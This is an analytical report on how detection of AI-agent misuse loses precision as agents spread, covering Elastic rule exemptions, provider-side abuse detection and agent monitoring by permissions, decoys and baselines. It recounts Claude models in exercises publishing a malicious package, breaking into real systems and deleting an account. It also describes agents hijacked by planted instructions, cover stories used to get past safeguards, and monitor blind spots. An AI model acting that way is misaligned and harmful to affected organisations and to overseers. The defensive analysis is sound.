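A rule's precision depends heavily on how often coding agents perform the action it detects. Suppose a company has 100,000 computers, of which 10 are compromised. During a month, an intruder decrypts browser passwords on eight of the compromised computers, and an honest program unrelated to AI does the same on two uncompromised ones. Another 20,000 uncompromised computers run a coding agent, and the table varies the share of them on which the agent decrypts browser data.

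| Agents that decrypt browser data in the month | Alarms | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 80% | 40,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 67% | 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 27% | 3,600 |
| 1 in 100 | 210 | 3.8% | 400 |
| 1 in 10 | 2,010 | 0.4% | 40 |

In every row, one computer in five runs an agent, so an alarm for the presence of an agent would have a likelihood ratio of at most 5. Decrypting passwords is much stronger evidence than that even in the last row, where more than 99% of the alarms it triggers are false.

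So these signals weaken more slowly than signals based on AI use itself, but they may weaken in sudden steps. Thousands of agents can share one skill. If the next version of a popular skill starts decrypting browser data, a company could drop several rows in the table within days, even if nobody there installs a new agent.

### Rules that needed exemptions within weeks

Some of the affected rules predate coding agents. Sophos wrote one of them more than five years ago to catch a way of assembling text that attackers used to disguise PowerShell commands. Agents now write PowerShell in a similar style, so Sophos has adjusted the rule to reduce false alarms.

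Elastic's changes are more informative because they concern rules it wrote specifically for AI tools. Elastic adjusted four of these rules together in March 2026, when they were between five weeks and three months old. A mirror of its rule collection reproduces the message attached to the change, alongside Elastic's *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* (2026).

| Behaviour that sets off the rule | Basis of the exemption | Noise removed | Greatest possible gain in precision |
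|---|---|---|---|
| An AI tool opens files that may hold passwords or keys | "Local State" files | 74% | 3.8 times |
| A program changes an AI tool's configuration | File locations | 19% | 1.2 times |
| An AI tool on a Mac contacts an unfamiliar domain | More familiar domains | 34% | 1.5 times |
| The agent OpenClaw starts a command shell or similar program | Commands that list nearby devices | 99% | 100 times |

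The message includes no counts and doesn't define "noise". The last column is calculated on the assumption that "noise" means all of a rule's alarms and that none of the removed alarms came from misuse. For example, if one of 1,000 OpenClaw alarms came from misuse, removing 990 of the harmless ones would raise precision from 0.1% to 10%.

Elastic cut the alarms by 99% by excluding four exact command lines, all versions of two commands that list devices on the local network. OpenClaw's use of these commands had apparently caused nearly all the alarms. An intruder might also list nearby devices to find the next target, but the rule would still fire if the intruder used OpenClaw to start a shell for something else. By late September, Elastic had exempted more variations, including one for Windows, and the rule was still labeled "Noise: High".

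Elastic widened its exemption for "Local State" files, which can hold an encrypted key to stored data in programs built on Chrome's code. In January, Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) exempted only Claude, and only when it opened its own file in its usual Windows folder. A later version added a second folder where Claude keeps the same file, which probably explains the 74% cut. Both exemptions carried little risk, since a program can be expected to read its own settings.

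By late September, Elastic had extended the exemption to any AI tool on its list and to other applications' key files ("Local State") in the same parts of a user's folders. An agent that opens one of these files no longer triggers the rule, though it still would if it then opened that application's saved passwords or cookies under their usual filenames. The rule covers only the AI tool's own process, so it would probably have missed Sophos's examples, in which the agent used PowerShell or Python for the reading or decrypting.

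The list of exempt domains has also grown. Elastic's rule for unfamiliar domains fires on a domain that it has not recorded in the past seven days. It started in December 2025 with 69 exempt entries. A version from after the March cut had 99, and by September Elastic had reached 106 without withdrawing any. Some additions, such as chatgpt.com and claude.ai, had been obvious omissions, but others, such as github.io, cover sites where anyone can publish. The list has exempted Google's APIs from the beginning, so the rule would not fire on a hijacked agent that took its orders from a Google spreadsheet, as the GRIDTIDE malware did.

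The smallest cut, 19%, affected Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* (2025), a rule meant to detect malware that adds commands to an AI tool's settings for the tool to run. The rule has to allow for tools changing their own files. In February, it already exempted temporary lock files and several files belonging to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant.

Elastic's explanatory notes state the rules' assumptions about which behaviors are rare. The rule on sensitive files calls access to stored credentials "unusual" for an AI tool, and *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* assumes that legitimate tools "rarely" encode data before sending it. A company can easily check these assumptions against its own records, but it needs to recheck them whenever a popular agent changes.

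### One session with two explanations

In July 2026, Elastic investigated a developer's Mac on which a single Claude Code session had set off several alarms. Two searches had led to it, one starting from a domain with a bad reputation and the other from related alerts on the computer. Alarms about tunnelling and VPN programs had begun three days earlier.

On 23 July, the recorded events included the following:

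1. Claude Code ran with an option that reduced the number of actions for which it needed a person's approval.
2. A script under Claude Code tried a login page at a temporary public web address until the page responded. It then sent a username and password and retrieved figures on spending. The session did much the same at a second such address, where it also retrieved figures on ads.
3. The session started a tunnel, a connection through an outside service that gives a program on the laptop a public web address without any change to the firewall.
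4. It installed files that make macOS start programs automatically. These appeared to keep a local dashboard and its tunnels running after a logout or restart, and one ran a check every 60 seconds.

All of this fits a developer who had built a private dashboard for advertising costs and wanted to reach it from elsewhere. The script waited for the dashboard to start, tested the login and made sure the link stayed up.

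The same activity also fits an attack. Malware contacts its server repeatedly until it gets an answer, and a tunnel that restarts automatically would give an outsider lasting access to a system meant to be private. The script's Russian status messages might make an analyst more suspicious, but legitimate developers also write in Russian.

Each trace was compatible with both explanations, so the records weren't enough to choose between them. Claude Code was genuine, signed software. The tunnel services were well known, and their bad reputation came from abuse by some of their customers, so it revealed little about this one. The login checks discarded the pages they received. The recorded commands showed what the agent had done, but not what somebody had asked it to do or whether that person was entitled to use the password.

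Other evidence might have shown which explanation was right. The developer could have explained the dashboard, and the conversation with Claude Code might have contained the request. Elastic recommends checking a user's conversation history when OpenClaw sets off an alarm, but its account of the Mac relies on records of programs, files and connections. Elastic advises analysts to write down both explanations when the evidence supports both.

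Some attempts to read stored credentials could be distinguished by whether the agent sought its own. Claude Code sometimes reads its own login token from the Mac's password store, which is documented behaviour. On another computer, Cursor tried to extract decrypted passwords from the password store and search them for access to other services, and Elastic's software blocked it.

### Exemptions for trusted agents

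The simplest way to restore an alarm's precision is to ignore whatever a trusted agent does. This makes sense when analysts would otherwise spend most of their time investigating approved software. In its rule notes, Elastic suggests exceptions to the OpenClaw rule for companies that have approved the tool, and says that approved automation may need an exemption from another rule.

Exempting a trusted program is risky because it may be following somebody else's instructions. An agent reads web pages, files and add-on skills, and an attacker can hide commands in any of them. Elastic wrote the OpenClaw rule after attackers published skills that ran disguised download commands to steal credentials and cryptocurrency. The Hacker News also warns that attackers can make an agent act against its own user within a trusted session. The agent's signature remains valid during such an attack, so an exemption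 based on the signature also covers the attacker's commands. It would also cover accidental damage by the agent.

In the row of the earlier table where 1 in 100 agents decrypts browser data, there are 210 alarms, eight of them correct. Suppose that in three of the eight intrusions, the attacker works through the company's own agent. If the company exempts everything agents do, seven alarms remain, five of them correct. Precision rises from 3.8% to 71%, but three intrusions no longer raise an alarm. Any attacker who learns of the exemption also has a reason to work through the agent.

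A narrower exemption would miss fewer attacks. If one known skill causes 190 of the 200 false alarms from agents, the company could exempt only that skill's exact chain of programs. That would leave 20 alarms, eight of them correct, for a precision of 40%. This works as long as no attacker uses or imitates the same chain, and the company would have to revise the exemption whenever the skill changes.

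Sophos and Elastic both conclude that some actions should raise an alarm whoever performs them. Sophos expects to adjust some rules for known agents but would still flag behaviour such as decrypting browser credentials, extracting stored passwords, writing to startup folders and switching from one system download tool to another. Elastic would still flag tunnels, passwords in web requests and programs that start automatically, and says that analysts should not automatically close such alerts just because Claude or Cursor started the chain of actions.

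This answer changes the alarm's purpose. Like Elastic's rule on connections to AI services, the alarm becomes weaker evidence of an intruder but still correctly identifies a risky action. Blocking can reduce the work of handling the extra alarms, because a rule that stops a certutil download doesn't need an analyst to decide first whether a person or an agent requested it. The drawback is that the developer's agent has to find another way to install Python.

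Some evidence suggests that the old signals still catch attackers. Elastic Security Labs analysed a breach at the AI company Hugging Face as a case of AI agent tactics, and matched every stage to rules it already offered. This supports keeping the rules, but matching them after the breach doesn't show how many harmless agents would have triggered them.

Elastic has also tried requiring more than one sign. In February 2026, it introduced a rule that raised a critical alert when almost any of its endpoint alarms occurred downstream of an AI tool (Elastic, 2026). By late November, the rule required at least two different kinds of alarm and excluded nine kinds, up from four. One excluded alarm is for AI tools that install programs that start automatically, which fired on the developer's Mac. That alarm still appears separately, but it doesn't count towards the combined alert.

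Defenders can also look for the conditions that make an agent dangerous. Elastic's *Update v8.19.27* added a rule that fires when somebody starts an agent with approval requests switched off. Elastic says this mode is meant for isolated test environments, but people often misuse it on ordinary, internet-connected computers. Developers like it because it saves time, so the alarm will seldom point to an intruder. It does identify computers where a malicious instruction could run without anybody's approval.

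Companies can also make some of these actions rare again by deciding what agents may do, which Sophos considers the broader question. If a company supplies Python on its computers in advance, Codex is less likely to need certutil to download it, so a certutil download on one of those computers would again be worth investigating.

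## What AI companies can see in their customers' activity

On the developer's Mac that Elastic investigated, the recorded commands didn't show what somebody had asked Claude Code to do. Anthropic, whose model received the request, was in a better position to know. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider receives everything the model works from. It can have five kinds of evidence that a victim's network lacks:

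- Prompts: the customer's instructions, in the customer's own words and language.
- Tool calls: the commands that the model asks the customer's software to run, and the results that the software sends back.
- Account links: network addresses, email addresses or reused instructions that connect one account with another.
- Payment details: who pays for an account, and with what kind of card.
- Request rates: how much each account sends and at what hours, which the provider can compare across all its customers.

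Prompts can reveal information that is missing from the finished text. The operators in OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in which they posed as Americans. Social media users saw only the posts. In an earlier case, OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025), the accounts were active during mainland Chinese business hours. Neither the language nor the hours would be strong evidence of misuse alone, because millions of honest people share them. But few honest customers ask in Chinese for opinions written as if by several different Americans. Some operators also disclose their methods, such as those in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), who had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid exposure.

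Tool calls can reveal how attackers developed an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents rebuilt the malware until nothing detected it. The model's provider could see the failed versions as well as the final one, which is the only version a victim's software encounters.

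Providers also can't see everything. Anthropic can't follow an influence campaign once the content is circulating, and encrypted messages can hide an abuser completely. In the SesameOp case, for example, OpenAI closed the account only after Microsoft shared its findings.

### An intrusion campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

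The operators chose a target, and their software divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password. The software gave these jobs to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. The operators approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and an operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

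Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, it mapped the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. Anthropic doesn't say how long the group had been active, what threshold the activity crossed, or how many innocent customers crossed the same threshold. The case shows that such detection is possible, but not how precise it is.

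The victims probably could not have found the campaign by looking for traffic to AI services, because the attackers ran their tools on their own testing machines. A victim's logs would contain scans and logins but no connection to Anthropic.

### What the same request rate would show now

At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations a second. Anthropic considers this proof that Claude was working autonomously, because no person could keep up that pace. The published figures are vague, however, and the peak may have been short, since 5,000 requests at three a second take only about 28 minutes.

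Honest customers can now easily reach the same rate. If a coding agent sends a request every ten seconds, a team of 30 agents sends three a second, or 86,400 in an eight-hour night. Such rates are presumably routine at companies like Stripe, where agents already do much of the coding. A high rate still shows that the requests are automated, but far more honest customers automate their requests now than in 2025.

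Another clue from the campaign has weakened for the same reason. Claude read much more data than it wrote, which Anthropic interpreted as a sign that it was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a person. A coding agent that reads a large program to fix one line produces the same imbalance.

An account's request rate is more informative when it departs from the account's own history. If a small shop's API key suddenly makes 200,000 requests a day instead of 200, somebody may have stolen it. Anthropic reports that criminals connected with the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. But a thief can hide in a busy customer's traffic. One French-speaking hacktivist wrote a tool that rotated among stolen keys so that his requests blended in with the owners' own.

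Investigators also used to take a sophisticated campaign against many victims as a sign of a state or a large criminal group, because few individuals could run one. But the same hacktivist, apparently working alone, got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic no longer considers sophistication a reliable signal of who is responsible.

### Influence campaigns with little traffic

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two campaigns that would have been hard to find by looking for high request rates. In one, Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) dates the articles from July 2025 to October 2026, which works out to six or seven a month. An honest freelance writer could easily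 ask ChatGPT to polish that many articles a month.

OpenAI had an advantage over an editor who received a pitch from one writer, because it could see that accounts in the same cluster were drafting pitches for all seven journalists. Other companies had further evidence about one of the seven, who claimed to be an American. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram's transparency information placed his account in Iran and that X showed a connection through a West Asian version of its app.

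The Russian campaign ran a research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, whose local staff apparently didn't know who employed them. The staff wrote most of its material themselves, so a detector of AI-written text would have been little help. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (2026) explains that these reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that the operators probably controlled the center. A few such documents are better evidence of control than thousands of requests, because an outsider has no reason to set the staff's wages.

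Prompts are not always reliable, though. The operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, perhaps to impress their superiors, so OpenAI needed outside evidence to check their claims. For example, they reported sending Peruvian schools a fake official email that asked them to hold events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist, and OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press.

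OpenAI rated the Russian campaign's impact at 5 on a six-point scale and the Iranian articles at 4. A French advertising agency that Anthropic investigated used Claude to help publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. Most drew little response, and Anthropic rated the impact at 2. Three campaigns can't establish a general rule, but a provider that investigated its heaviest users first would have reached the French agency, the least effective of the three, before the others.

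Outsiders sometimes find the abuse first. Anthropic removed an account behind a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates Russian influence. The operation had ties to Politology, an organisation that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group's network. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that All Eyes on Wagner had also found invoices for Politology's ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions. A provider has its own payment records, but it needs someone to tell it which customer in them to investigate.

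One simple outside check is to ask people whether they belong to an institute that lists them, and this works equally well however many of them use chatbots. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts. The institute's website listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. According to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, none of them had heard of the institute.

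### One billion accounts

Providers need several kinds of evidence partly because they have so many customers. Suppose a provider has one billion accounts, 10,000 of which are abusive, and an automatic check catches 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. The check finds 9,000 abusive accounts but also flags 999,990 honest ones, so about 0.9% of the flagged accounts are abusive. If each review took ten minutes, the provider would need about 84 people working full time for a year to review them all.

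If the provider runs a second, independent check with the same error rates on the flagged accounts, it catches 8,100 of the 9,000 abusive accounts and wrongly flags only about 1,000 of the honest ones. Precision rises to 89%. Each check has a likelihood ratio of 900, and the ratios of independent checks multiply, so together they have a ratio of 810,000. But 1,900 abusive accounts now escape detection instead of 1,000.

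Two checks are seldom independent in practice, because the same honest behaviour often sets off both. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, will trigger a check for scanning tools and are much more likely than other customers to trigger one for password cracking. Two AI models that read the same conversation may also misunderstand it in the same way.

The table shows the effect of varying how often the second check repeats the first check's mistakes, assuming that the second check still catches 8,100 abusive accounts.

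| Honest accounts flagged by the first check that the second also flags | False flags remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1,000 | 89% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 45% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 1.6% |

The spread of legitimate AI use can also weaken a pair of checks faster than a single one. Suppose that honest customers start using agents, and each check's false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1% as a result. Even if the checks are independent, about 100,000 honest accounts will fail both, and the pair's precision will fall from 89% to 7.5%. The likelihood ratio falls tenfold for each check and a hundredfold for the pair.

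OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes focusing on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. This helps only if the parts of the pattern provide different information. A hundred scans by one tester are hardly better evidence of abuse than ten. Invoices and Instagram's location records are valuable partly because they come from outside the AI provider, so whatever makes an honest customer look odd to the provider is unlikely to affect those records.

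### Security professionals and verified access

Many of the honest accounts that fail several checks probably belong to security professionals. The group behind the 2025 intrusion campaign relied mostly on standard tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which penetration testers also use. Its cover story was what a real tester would have told Claude. The main difference between a tester and an attacker is whether the target's owner has agreed to the test, and a user can't prove that in a conversation with a model.

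Providers have responded with verified-access programmes, also called trusted access. Customers who verify their identity and the work they do can use models or abilities that the provider restricts for others.

Verification can also help with detection. In the table's third row, 100,000 honest accounts failed both checks. Suppose 80,000 of them belong to security professionals, and 90% of these get verified. The provider can then compare those 72,000 accounts with other security professionals rather than the general public. Among the remaining flagged accounts, precision rises from 7.5% to 22% if no abusers are verified.

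That condition may not hold, because a person can be both a real security professional and a criminal. One attacker in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Two operators in a Chinese group that targeted about fifty organisations were university students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for a job at another. Verification, like the signature on a web agent's request, identifies the customer but does not show what the customer intends to do.

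If a provider stopped monitoring verified customers, criminals would also have more reason to steal those customers' accounts. Anthropic reports that some groups already try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. A Russian-speaking criminal tried to reach an unreleased Claude model by attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, but failed. He had also set up fake verification pages for other services. Victims completed a genuine identity check on these pages while he captured the verified session, so checking documents alone would not have stopped him.

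A provider could make verification more useful by asking testers which systems they have permission to attack and comparing that list with the addresses in their agents' tool calls. A scan of a ministry that isn't on the list would remain suspicious no matter how many honest testers used the model. Some testers would object, since their contracts may forbid them to name their clients.

### Many accounts, several providers

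A provider sees accounts, which don't always correspond to people. Some of the largest cases of abuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing this to Claude without permission, through networks of fraudulent accounts. For simplicity, the table divides the traffic evenly among the accounts.

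| Company and period | Requests | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

Alibaba's accounts together sent about 35 requests a second, but each averaged less than one a minute. Moonshot's accounts, at six requests a day each, were less active than those of many people who use a chatbot at work. The abuse is therefore hard to see until somebody connects the accounts. Anthropic looks for technical details that tie accounts to the same proxy service, which relays requests to hide where they come from, and then tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts. Banning accounts is not enough, because the traffic can move to other accounts, as Alibaba's quickly did after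 Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000.

Many people can also share one account. More than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller used a single account to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, so a baseline for that account would not describe any of them individually. One of these customers drafted an entire grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour.

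Abusers can also divide their work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different AI models at different stages. In a case from Anthropic's report, a platform for virologists in regions where Claude is unavailable sent biology questions to a more permissive model if Claude would refuse them. The developer's test of this feature failed if such a question reached Claude. The platform filtered out the prompts that would have set off an alarm, so Anthropic was more likely to receive the harmless part of the work. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies affected, which could allow them to combine their evidence.

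### Privacy and private models

The virology platform also used a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't keep customers' prompts and answers. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. A provider may still be able to screen each request as it arrives, but it can't review old conversations when a later clue makes them look suspicious. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it had connected with the platform. The developer returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

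Monitoring that can catch a careful abuser also exposes honest people's secrets. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed some requests to Claude while letting the customers who sent them think they were using Moonshot's own model. One of these customers was an engineer whose requests contained internal code and working passwords from several large companies. He had not chosen to send Anthropic anything, but its investigators could examine the material and describe it in a public report.

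None of this monitoring covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. No provider then receives the prompts or tool calls, and there is no account to close. Abusers already choose models partly by their safeguards. Staff at Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's, because they thought the safeguards were weaker. People who fear monitoring have a similar reason to run a model privately. A provider that catches fewer abusers therefore can't tell from its own records whether it has deterred them or lost sight of them. If they have moved to models they run themselves, the remaining evidence is on the victims' computers and networks, or in whatever the abusers publish.

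## Keeping the monitoring of AI agents useful as use grows

An attacker who runs an open-weight model leaves no records with an AI provider, but a company that runs its own agents can log every command they issue and decide in advance what each agent is for. Choosing what to look for in the logs is harder, because much of what made agents stand out in 2025 is now ordinary.

Monitors can sort signals by whether honest users will also produce them once agents are common. Honest agents will work at night, send thousands of requests, read far more than they write and switch tools when one fails, so rules based on these behaviors will be useful only for a limited time. Honest agents have much less reason to wipe a working database, log in to a stranger's server or use a password that no task needs. Signals based on harmful outcomes, breaches of an agent's stated permissions, contact with decoy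 credentials and departures from an agent's own past behavior should therefore stay useful longer.

### Harm without a malicious user

None of these signals requires a malicious user, which matters because agents can do harm without one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, though nobody had asked them to attack a real system. The exercises had fictional targets and, according to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

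In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 read that a user at a fictional company regularly installed a Python package that did not yet exist. The model published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. In another exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded the email addresses of the real company's users and deleted an account.

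Anthropic attributes this behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, since the models tended to explain away signs that the internet was real. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

Anthropic then tested which of its monitors would have caught the three cases it had studied most closely. The classifiers that block hacking by ordinary customers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each case, and a single flag is enough to end a session. But Anthropic does not use these classifiers in hacking exercises because they flag too much there. Every honest run in such an exercise looks like an attack, so attack-like behaviour is almost no evidence of misuse, though it would be strong evidence in an accounts department.

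### Harmful outcomes

Some alarms respond to what an action would do, such as publishing private data or deleting a working system. These alarms are correct even when an honest agent sets them off, as are the alarms for risky actions on workplace computers. They therefore won't necessarily become less precise as more people use agents.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks an agent's proposed actions before they run. At Anthropic, it stopped Claude from posting an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. It also stopped a mass deletion that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

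Serious accidents also happen in ordinary use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and the sample included only flagged ones, so these figures don't show how common such accidents are overall.

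An alarm based on outcomes can come too late. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, but the fifteen systems had already installed it. A monitor that acts earlier has to predict the outcome, which often depends on facts outside the command. The same command can send code to a team's private repository or to a public one, so auto mode now checks the destination first.

An agent's commands and their results sometimes do not show the harm at all. With an unreleased research model, one of Anthropic's monitors found nothing to flag in either, and would have caught the incident only because the model remarked on the harm it had done.

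### Stated permissions

Behaviour alone may not show whether an agent is doing something it shouldn't. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) illustrates this with an AI agent and an ordinary program that run the same script and make the same pattern of connections. A rule based only on behaviour has to flag both or neither. Whether a tool is authorised depends on its identity and the company's policy, so a monitor needs information about both.

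*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving the monitor a profile of each agent's purpose, authorised workflows and scope. A travel-booking agent that opens the payroll database breaches its profile, no matter how many other agents in the company open databases every day.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) provides some evidence that this approach holds up when circumstances change. A hijacked agent is one that follows instructions an attacker has planted in something it reads. The researchers trained detectors on one collection of agent runs and tested them on another. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random hijacked run higher than a random normal one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5.

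On the new collection, the trained detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.52. AlignmentCheck, which had no training on either collection, scored 0.930. It checks whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set, a test that makes sense whatever tools the agent has.

However, a signal that lasts can still be weak. If 2% of runs were hijacked, AlignmentCheck's rule for raising an alarm would have a precision of only 9.6% with the open model the researchers used. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5.

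The other weakness is that somebody has to state the permissions. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the model could attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to give the monitor the same limits. Clear limits may also prevent harm. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 case, the model went on to engage with the real company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

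Permissions are also useless for detecting misuse if they allow everything. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. An agent with such permissions can do a lot of damage without breaching them.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake password or key that no legitimate task needs, so its use suggests that somebody is trying credentials they found while looking around. The idea predates AI agents. *PHANTOM* (2026) describes honeywords, which are fake passwords stored among real ones. Someone who steals and cracks the password file cannot tell which passwords are real, and using a fake one alerts the server.

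In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys on AI agents whose task was to export protected records. In a first trial, the system leaked a real key on one page and offered decoys elsewhere. In both sessions with decoys, the agent used the real key and ignored the decoys. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a small model and changed what the agent found on the leaking page.

| What the page contained | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the decoy exposed the agent |
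|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | None |
| Nothing | 0 of 20 | None |
| A decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key was what prevented misuse, and the decoy only helped detect it. With only 20 sessions, the true detection rate could be as low as about 76%. Results may also differ with larger models or in real systems.

Legitimate agents can also use decoy keys. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the decoy, which looked like a leaked key, and lost its access. A human employee would seldom do this, but an agent may try any key that looks useful. If 95% of misused agents take a decoy and only one legitimate agent in 10,000 does, the likelihood ratio is 9,500. If 1.9% of legitimate agents take it, the ratio falls to 50.

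Careful placement of decoys can keep that share low. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), the software that runs an agent's tools takes real credentials from a separate store, and the decoys appear only in the text the model reads, so ordinary tool use never involves a decoy. Ghifiardi also recommends a mild, reversible response, such as suspending the agent's access for 15 minutes, because the agent may be innocent.

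*Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can recognise some decoy systems, so an untouched decoy does not prove that a network is safe. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre drew on a pilot project with 121 organisations to warn that badly configured decoys can miss threats and create a false sense of security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. It also warned that decoys need constant adjustment.

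### An agent's own record

An agent that has only drafted invoices stands out when it starts scanning the network, even if half the company's other agents do too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends recording each deployment's usual mix of tools, rate of activity and command details.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used this method to find runs in which a customer-service agent had quietly failed. They recorded the model's internal activity at each step of successful runs. They then measured how many standard deviations each step of a new run was from the average for successful runs, and gave the run the score of its most unusual step. The method's AUROC was 0.787, higher than that of judging runs by their length or wording.

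In Naagarajan and Streif's main tests, the alarm threshold allowed 10% of good runs to set off an alarm, so the likelihood ratio could be at most 10, even if the alarm caught every failure. They recommend using the scores to decide which runs to review first. Their study concerned failed tasks rather than misuse, but a misuse alarm with the same false-alarm rate would have the same limit.

The method also needs a record of good behaviour, which new agents don't have. Replacing the model behind an agent may suddenly change how the agent behaves, and the old record would then no longer describe its behaviour.

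### Combining weak signals

Suppose one agent in 10,000 is working for an attacker, and a particular agent shows three signals. It sends requests at a high rate, which 80% of misused agents and 60% of legitimate ones do, so the likelihood ratio is 1.33. It is also behaving differently than it has in the past, which is true of 80% of misused agents and 10% of legitimate ones, so the ratio is 8. Finally, it has used a decoy credential, which has a ratio of 50.

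| Evidence so far | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01% |
| High request rate | 1.33 | 0.013% |
| Departure from its own record | 10.7 | 0.11% |
| Use of a decoy credential | 533 | 5.1% |

If the signals are independent, the ratios multiply to about 533, which raises the probability of misuse from 0.01% to about 5%. That is enough to justify a review or a short suspension, but about 19 out of 20 agents with this combination of signals would still be in legitimate use.

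Signals add less evidence when they share a cause. An honest agent given an unfamiliar task may depart from its record and, while exploring, also take a decoy. Suppose that all the honest agents that take decoys are among the 10% that depart from their records. Then 19% of that group take decoys, compared with 1.9% of all honest agents. Among agents that have departed from their records, taking a decoy therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 5, because 95% of misused agents and 19% of honest ones do so. The combined ratio falls to 53, and the probability of misuse falls to about 0.5%.

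Extra signals may add little in practice. Naagarajan and Streif combined the model's internal activity with tool errors and the wording of the conversation, and obtained an AUROC of 0.813, compared with about 0.8 for the best single signal.

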